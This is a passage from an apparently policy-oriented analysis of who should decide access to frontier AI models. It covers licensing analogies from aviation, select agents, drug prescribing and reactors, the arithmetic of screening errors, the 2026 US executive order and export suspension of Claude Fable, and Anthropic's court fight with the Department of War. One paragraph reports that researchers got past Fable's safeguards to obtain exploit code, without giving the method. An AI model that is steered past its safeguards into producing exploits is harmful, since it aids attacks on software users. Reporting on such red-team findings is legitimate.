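The co-pilot's medical certificate was valid too. It recorded an earlier episode of severe depression and would have become invalid if he had relapsed. From December 2014 he consulted several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. According to BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, neither he nor his doctors told the authorities, so the authorities and the airline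 could not have stopped him from flying.

BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance to replace his income if he became unfit to fly. German rules were also unclear about when a doctor should break confidentiality to protect the public. BEA recommended support programmes for pilots and ways to reduce the financial harm of losing a licence.

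He was seriously ill, so criminals may not behave as he did. But his case does show that a test of skill doesn't measure whether someone will use that skill to do harm. Airlines had fitted strong cockpit doors to keep attackers out, and the door on his plane kept out the people trying to stop him.

BEA's explanation also suggests a danger in making a licence too valuable to lose. If a security tester's career depended on access to one AI system, the tester would have a reason to hide the theft of a password or a test that had gone wrong. To encourage honest reports, those who run an access scheme should therefore suspend people briefly while they investigate, and withdraw access permanently only for serious misconduct.

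### Permits that check the person

Some permits do try to screen out people with bad intentions. The U.S. Code restricts access to certain germs and toxins, known as select agents, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must first decide that a person has a legitimate need to handle them, then send the person's name to the government for a check by the Attorney General. It must resubmit the name at least every five years. The Attorney General checks for specific facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or commitment to a mental institution.

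The Federal Select Agent Program is small. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with active approvals, and it denied access to 18 people, compared with 17 the year before (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024). These figures don't give a refusal rate, because many of the active approvals date from earlier years. They also don't show how many dangerous people the check missed or discouraged from applying. The programme recorded no thefts in 2024. Laboratories reported nine losses, but eight were record-keeping errors and they recovered the material in the ninth.

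Even a small scheme can be slow at first. The FBI, which carries out the checks, had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003. By the following June it had cut the number to 401, and it later routinely decided applications within 45 days. It also set up an appeal process. A 45-day wait would use up much of a head start that lasts only a few months.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are a hard case for this kind of screening. Somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. His guilt remains disputed because he died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

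The present checks on individuals began after the anthrax letters, so they could not have stopped the attack. But Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for it, had a legitimate need for anthrax and no disqualifying criminal record, and he kept his access for years after the checks began. If the FBI was right, the checks approved the person who had carried out the attack. The government responded in 2012 by requiring laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess staff continually and encourage colleagues to report worrying behaviour.

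To prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids, an American doctor must first have a state medical licence, which depends on competence, and then register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Since 2023 most doctors have also had to complete eight hours of training on addiction. The proposed AI course is about as long, but the doctors' training comes on top of a medical degree.

During the opioid crisis, some registered doctors were competent and had passed the checks but still sold prescriptions for cash. Pharmacies report controlled prescriptions to state databases, so investigators can notice when one doctor prescribes far more than others nearby. The companies that host AI models can also look for unusual patterns, although requests to a model are harder to interpret than pill counts.

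The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate reactors, and each licence covers a particular plant. Candidates take a written exam and show that they can operate that plant, partly in a simulator. The licence lasts six years but ends early if the operator leaves the company. Plants must also investigate the backgrounds of staff who work there unescorted, assess them psychologically and test them at random for drugs and alcohol. Other operators are usually in the control room, and automatic systems can shut down the reactor if all the operators make a mistake.

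| Permission | Test of skill | Check on intentions | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI driver's licence (proposed) | A short course and a test | None | Normally for life |
| Select-agent approval | None by the government; the laboratory trains its staff | Legitimate need and a government check; continual assessment for the most dangerous agents | Checked again at least every five years |
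| Controlled-drug registration | A state medical licence and eight hours of training | Disciplinary and criminal history; prescription records | Three years for doctors |
| Reactor operator's licence | Written and practical exams for one plant | Background, psychological and drug checks by the plant | Six years, or until the operator leaves |

The three existing schemes all rely on an institution that sees the person at work. A laboratory, pharmacy or power company may notice something an exam or criminal record would not reveal. Independent AI researchers have no such institution. A professional body could partly fill the gap by vouching for its members and investigating complaints, but it would see much less of their daily work than an employer does.

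### What happens when the check makes mistakes

Every check lets some dangerous people through and refuses some harmless ones, and the numbers depend heavily on how many people apply. Suppose a check catches 90% of people with bad intentions and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be very accurate for a prediction of future behaviour. The table applies these rates to a general licence for 1.2 billion users and a narrow one for 20,000 people who want an AI that refuses fewer requests. It assumes that one in 100,000 general users intends serious harm, compared with one in 1,000 of those who ask for the more dangerous tool.

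| | General licence | Narrow licence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1.2 billion | 20,000 |
| Applicants with bad intentions | 12,000 | 20 |
| Caught by the check | 10,800 | 18 |
| Missed by the check | 1,200 | 2 |
| Harmless people refused | About 12 million | About 200 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 12 |

The general licence excludes about 1,100 harmless people for every dangerous one it stops. If all those harmless people appealed and each appeal took an hour, 6,000 officials would need a year to hear them. One official could hear the 200 appeals under the narrow licence in five weeks. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that online platforms that screen transactions have the same problem, since even a low error rate affects millions.

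A more accurate check would not make the general licence workable. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 1,000, it would still refuse 1.2 million harmless people. The AI driver's licence would avoid most of these refusals by having no background check, but it would also admit nearly all of the 12,000 people with bad intentions, since they could complete the course like everyone else.

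The narrow licence admits a higher proportion of people who mean harm, about one in 10,000 compared with about one in 990,000 under the general licence, and gives each of them a more powerful tool. Determined attackers may also prepare better for the check. If the check caught only half of them, ten would get in instead of two. Any of them could do a great deal of damage, so a narrow licence needs monitoring after approval. Closely monitoring 20,000 people is expensive but possible, unlike monitoring a billion.

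Real error rates are unknown, and different assumptions would give different results. If one general user in 100 had bad intentions, refusing 12 million harmless people might be justified because it would stop nearly 11 million dangerous ones. But that rate would mean 12 million people were trying to do serious harm with AI, and there is no sign of that.

These figures support leaving ordinary use to safeguards that apply to everyone, and requiring a licence only for access to models that refuse fewer requests in fields such as hacking or dangerous biology. Such a licence could borrow from all three existing schemes. Applicants would show a legitimate need, as select-agent laboratories must for their staff, and would already hold a qualification in their own profession, as doctors do. They would take a practical test on the model they planned to use, including how to keep it within bounds,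 and the licence would lapse when a substantially different model replaced it.

Renewing licences would be a burden if developers released new versions every few months. A short test for users on what had changed would usually be enough, as long as somebody had first tested the new model itself. The burden would fall hardest on small firms and freelancers, who can't spread it over a large team.

The licence requirement would also need to end once a free model with the same abilities appeared, because everyone the check had refused, 200 harmless people and 18 dangerous ones, could then download it.

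## When the government decides: the United States in 2026

A licensing scheme for AI users would need an act of Congress. Without such an act, the Trump administration gained a large say in 2026 over who could use the strongest American models. It relied on a voluntary programme, an export order and private requests to developers. The administration denies that it approves releases.

### Executive Order 14409

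President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four steps, which developers join only if they choose to:

1. Officials build classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
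2. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Trump added that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models.

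Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. News reports often wrongly described the period as a month of review before public release. The order has no criteria for choosing the partners and no limit on how long they may have the model to themselves. In principle, a developer and the government could agree never to release the model to the public.

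Trump also told the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations had little chance of getting onto Anthropic's first list. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes it is unclear how agencies would pay for the help.

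### Nineteen days without Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government directed the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

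The directive could reach people inside the country because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule works reasonably well for a laboratory that employs a few foreign engineers, but it became a general ban when applied to a service with hundreds of millions of users, because Anthropic could not separate them by nationality. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

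Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The concern came from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

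According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, any hacking ability the directive took away was available elsewhere, so there was no marginal risk and the usual argument for restriction fails. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the company changed them.

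The change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He may have meant only that the model was now harder to misuse, but companies could not tell from that word what they would have to do to avoid a ban.

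In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued work the company was already doing. The timing makes it hard to know how freely Anthropic offered the rest.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Two White House offices asked it to give the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving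 access "customer by customer".

OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI had agreed to the preview because it thought this was the surest way to release the model widely within weeks.

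OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best product off the market with a few hours' notice at most. Companies also weren't sure who was in charge, since the export order came from Commerce and the request to OpenAI came from the White House.

In July, CNBC reported that officials were also deciding who could join the developers' existing programmes. The partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company that complies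 out of fear of the consequences has still made the decision itself.

### The secret framework and the White House accord

On 4 August, officials showed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies the finished or nearly finished framework for the June order, but the White House decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A group of officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews.

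During the 30 days, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. That would be a rare outside check on a company's staff. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, so employees could still use a new model freely for months before the company submitted it.

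The framework excludes open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. The administration was negotiating separately over whether to restrict the use of Chinese models. Until it restricts them, the review applies to the companies most willing to cooperate.

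On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that there are no penalties for breaking it, and that the signatories did not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards the auditors will use.

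According to CNA, the White House announced in December that the companies are to have the internal team and the auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. These measures do not affect who may use the models.

### The argument for government control

The administration has not set out a general theory of why it should influence access, but the usual argument has four premises:

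1. Some AI models can endanger national security.
2. Elected officials are responsible for national security, and voters can punish them if they fail.
3. Governments hold secret intelligence about attackers that companies lack.
4. Only a government can bind every company, including one that would rather sell early than wait.

The conclusion is that an elected government should decide who gets these models. Developers partly agree. On the day of the June directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it did so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. An OpenAI executive quoted by Just Security said no laboratory should make such decisions alone.

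The premise about intelligence is plausible, but the June case does little to support it because the evidence came from a company's researchers. Intelligence would probably be more useful for judging applicants than models. A spy agency may know that a respectable-looking security firm works for a hostile state, which no identity document would reveal.

A better reason for government control is that governments can bind every company. A developer that delays a release on its own loses customers to one that doesn't. A rule for all developers removes that penalty. But the administration insists that its programme is voluntary. If so, a reckless developer can stay out, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap. If companies can't safely refuse, the programme can bind them, but it then works like the mandatory scheme that Trump's order ruled out.

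Voters can punish officials for failure only if they know what the officials did. They could see that Fable had disappeared, but they can't see which organisations the government favoured or turned down. Trump also can't run for a third term, so voters can punish only his party.

The government also has its own interests in these models. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the agency also breaks into foreign computers. Early access to a model could help it find flaws it would rather exploit than report. If each of Anthropic's three main releases between June and November had gone through a full 30-day review, officials would have had about 90 days with models that outside defenders could not yet use. The order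 allows for restrictions on how officials use a model during the review, but the public can't read them.

### The five conditions applied to the government

The June directive and the choice of trusted partners are different kinds of decision, and one meets the five conditions for a legitimate gatekeeper better than the other.

| Condition | The June directive | The choice of trusted partners |
|---|---|---|
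| Authority granted beforehand | Congress gave the executive power over exports, with other technologies in mind | No statute; an executive order invites companies to cooperate |
| Published criteria | None for AI models of this kind | None |
| Reasons | A letter without details | None made public |
| Appeal | No independent body reviewed it; Anthropic negotiated | None in the order |
| Public can change the rule or remove the decider | Yes, through elections and Congress | Yes, but the public can't see the rule |

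The government does much better than a developer on the last condition, because Americans can vote out a president but not the founders of Anthropic. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's main order on AI when he took office in January 2025. However, the foreigners who lost access in June can't vote in US elections.

Rights of appeal are weaker here than they are for pilots. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The main export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency, though a company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional.

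### Whether an election is enough

Even in an emergency, a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution. A defender of the administration could say that voters chose the president to protect the country, and that he needs no other authorisation in an emergency. Harry Truman relied on a similar argument in April 1952, when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman had won an election, and his generals did need steel, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

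Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. The June directive is arguably authorised, because Congress has legislated on exports. But a court might doubt that Congress meant to let officials use that power to switch off a service for Americans too, although Anthropic itself switched it off. Congress has been silent on the choice of trusted partners.

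The administration's best legal argument is that it needs no authority to make a request. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it thought unsuitable for young people, thanked them for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. It had no power to ban anything, but police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done, and the books disappeared from the shops. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. Whether the request to OpenAI was similar depends on what officials said in private and on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

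The philosophical problem is much like the legal one. An election authorises someone to use the powers of an office, and those powers have limits that voters also rely on. Lazar's secretly appointed litter constables would have no authority even if an elected mayor had picked them, because nobody could check what they were entitled to do.

The June directive could still have met the milder, emergency version of the first condition if the administration had asked Congress for a law. Instead, the administration wrote a framework that it would not publish, and by early December Congress had not passed a law on who may use frontier models or when developers may release them.

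### Secrecy and favouritism

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because foreign governments could learn from a published test of hacking ability which attacks worry American officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Trump's order accordingly classifies the testing process, but it doesn't require the administration to keep the rest of the framework secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether officials were withholding the rest for national security or to avoid outside criticism.

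In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable and that some details should stay classified. But for decades American export rules have combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. The government could similarly publish what kinds of ability trigger a review, how long a review may last, and how it chooses partners. By August about 100 organisations had early access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

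De Mooy also wants written reasons, an appeal to a different authority and yearly statistics, none of which would reveal a test question. If the time for review ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Officials might object that an understaffed review could then let a dangerous model through. De Mooy partly answers this by allowing a limited delay while officials gather more evidence.

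A secret list also makes favouritism hard to detect. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner imagines the government giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or a president delaying one company's release while approving a rival's because his family had invested in the rival. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that another administration might legitimately have taken similar action against Mythos. His concern is based on how this administration, which was already in court with Anthropic over a military contract dispute, has treated its opponents.

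Just Security argues that the leading developers may also gain from the arrangement. They helped to design the framework, and the order mentions no other group outside government that was to take part. They can present their own choices as decisions of the state, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. Within a day of the order, a law firm was advising companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic in much the same way that spring, so government involvement changed whom they lobbied but not the need to lobby.

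Conner's centre is on the political left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-wing think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the June order as creating an involuntary licensing scheme in practice. The comparison with licensing is fair about the burden on companies, which had good reason after June to wait for permission. But it is too generous in another respect, because pilots have published requirements and an independent appeal, which the scheme lacks. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* who had been allowed to read the framework and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

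### What Congress could authorise

The president could also use other old laws. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Using it to compel developers to hand over their models would at least make the compulsion explicit. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses an old law to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. A company could argue that who controls frontier AI is such a decision.

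A new law would take longer but be much harder to challenge. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Officials could still act within hours, which was most of what made the June directive useful to them, but they would then have to defend the restriction before a judge.

Several bills and drafts cover parts of the problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed that threshold, which they can't do with a classified test. However, additional training can make a model more dangerous while adding little to the total. The AI Incident Reporting Act would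 make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, also before Congress, includes a plan for outside evaluators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block dangerous training runs. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow self-improvement that could give one company's insiders a large lead.

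David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company was writing rules to suit itself. Compliance costs do favour large developers, but the 60-to-90-day wait would burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. An unwritten system of White House requests also favours some companies, those with good connections there.

These proposals mainly concern how companies build, test and release models. A hospital that wants early access to a hacking model would still not know who decides or how to apply. A law on access would have to name the agency responsible, define which kinds of organisation qualify, give rejected applicants a quick appeal and set an expiry date.

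### Free speech and the licensing of models

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before anyone speaks. Whether this protection applies to AI depends on what the government is controlling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting a model's weights is weaker, since they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone could read. The First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model's help, as it does their other writing.

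A court might therefore uphold a licensing requirement based on what a model can do, such as hacking into a power station, but it would be much more likely to strike down one that let officials refuse a licence because of the opinions a model expresses. Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, and a standard as loose as "alignment" with American interests would make that easier.

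Procedure also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. It held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short fixed time and prove that the film is unprotected, and that a judge must decide promptly. Courts have relaxed these requirements for licences that don't depend on content, and they might not apply them in full to an AI model. If they did, a classified threshold would be hard to defend, because a developer can't contest the result of a test it isn't allowed to see.

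## Who sets the purposes: Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US government helps decide who may use some AI models, but it is also a customer, and a developer's usage policy may prohibit some of the uses it wants. In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in public and then in two courts over who should decide what Anthropic's models are used for.

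### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

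Military users worked under looser rules than other customers and could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. But Anthropic always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. These limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

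In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

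Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had plenty of other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

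Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department the same day.

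Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Why two statutes gave two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, a three-judge appeals panel refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September.

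| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department acted over a contract term |
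| Notice beforehand | The Constitution required it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Measures struck down | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "manipulate" has no such connotation. According to the National Law Review, the majority thought § 4713 covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but motive mattered only under § 3252.

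The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording of the statutes doesn't explain. Lin relied on Michael's risk assessment, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on the timing of the ban, one day after Amodei's public refusal. The majority in Washington replied that the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and removed the company only when it rejected a term the department considered essential. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the designation.

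The courts were also judging different measures. Lin was reviewing the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott, while the Washington case concerned only the department's own systems and contracts. Retaliation is easier to see in a ban that covers the Department of Veterans Affairs than in a decision to remove a supplier from military networks.

The Washington ruling has had more effect on contractors. A later article in the National Law Review advises them to treat the designation as in force, although Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the other designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The administration opposed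 the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as is publicly known, the court had not decided whether to take the case by 5 December.

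### The democratic argument

The government's case in court was about risk, but Hegseth also made an argument about democracy. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Decisions about how a country fights and whom it watches should belong to people whom voters can remove.
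2. Voters can remove the president, and through the president the officials who run the armed forces.
3. Voters can't remove the executives of a supplier.
4. A supplier that forbids a lawful use of its product takes part of the decision for itself.

On this view, suppliers should not limit lawful uses. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a similar case to the Washington court. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argued in its brief that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Anthropic accepts much of this. In his statement refusing Hegseth's terms, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

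The argument deserves serious attention from people who like Anthropic's two limits. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships. Musk said he feared a wider war, and he may have been right, but nobody had elected him to make that decision. Another AI supplier might forbid the army to use its model to defend a country the supplier's founder dislikes. Anyone who would find that outrageous but accepts Anthropic's limits needs a reason for treating the two cases differently, other than that Anthropic's limits are better.

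### Is refusing to sell a way of governing?

One difference is that Anthropic's policy applied only to its own product. The department could still have built an autonomous weapon with another company's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to a new supplier. On this view the fourth premise is false, because a company that won't sell its product for one purpose leaves the buyer free to pursue it by other means.

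Drug companies have done something similar. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the distribution of its medicines to stop American states from using them in lawful executions. The restrictions made lethal injection harder to carry out, but states looked for other drugs and methods, and in 2024 Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas.

The reply is that a supplier's limit becomes more like a law when the buyer has no good alternative, as with the towns that Otter Tail refused to supply. The department did have good alternatives in February, by Hegseth's account of his other suppliers. OpenAI's contracts reportedly rule out much the same two uses, but how far they restrict the department depends on their wording, since a promise to obey the law adds very little.

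Timing also matters, because the department can plan around the supplier if it knows a fixed rule before it signs, whereas having to seek permission during an operation gives the supplier a part in that operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, the democratic argument is a strong objection to that offer, even though Anthropic may have meant it as a concession. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

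### Uses that no law forbids yet

The department's clause covers any lawful use, including uses that are lawful because nobody had thought of them when the laws were written. Voters have had no chance to consider those uses, whereas they have arguably endorsed the ones that a legislature considered and allowed.

AI could greatly expand government surveillance without any change in the law. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Until recently, the cost of labour limited what anyone could do with such data. If an analyst needs an hour to assemble one person's movements, contacts and purchases into a profile, profiling 340 million Americans would take 170,000 analysts working for a year. A capable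 model could do most of that work.

The rules on autonomous weapons are also thin. The department's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote that policy and can change it, which gives it a good deal of control over what counts as lawful under its contracts.

A defender of the department can reply that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and that a company has no more right to do so than anyone else. This is correct in principle, but Congress may take years, and some rule will apply until then. The department will notice at once if a supplier's limit is too strict, and can complain to Congress or change supplier. But if the department's use is too broad, the people it is watching may never find out, so nobody will complain. This is a reason to tolerate private limits on secret uses for a while, and a weaker reason to tolerate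 them on uses the public can see.

### The president and the rest of the government

Hegseth's version of the argument leaves out Congress. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Members of Congress also answer to voters, many of whom chose a different president. An official who objects that a contractor is overriding democracy should therefore be able to show that Congress has authorised the disputed use, or at least left the decision to the executive.

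The department seems to have given Congress little thought when it made the § 3252 designation. The statute required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he sent six identical letters without any such discussion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had meant the other statute for threats such as foreign sabotage and doubted that it was meant for a case like this. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

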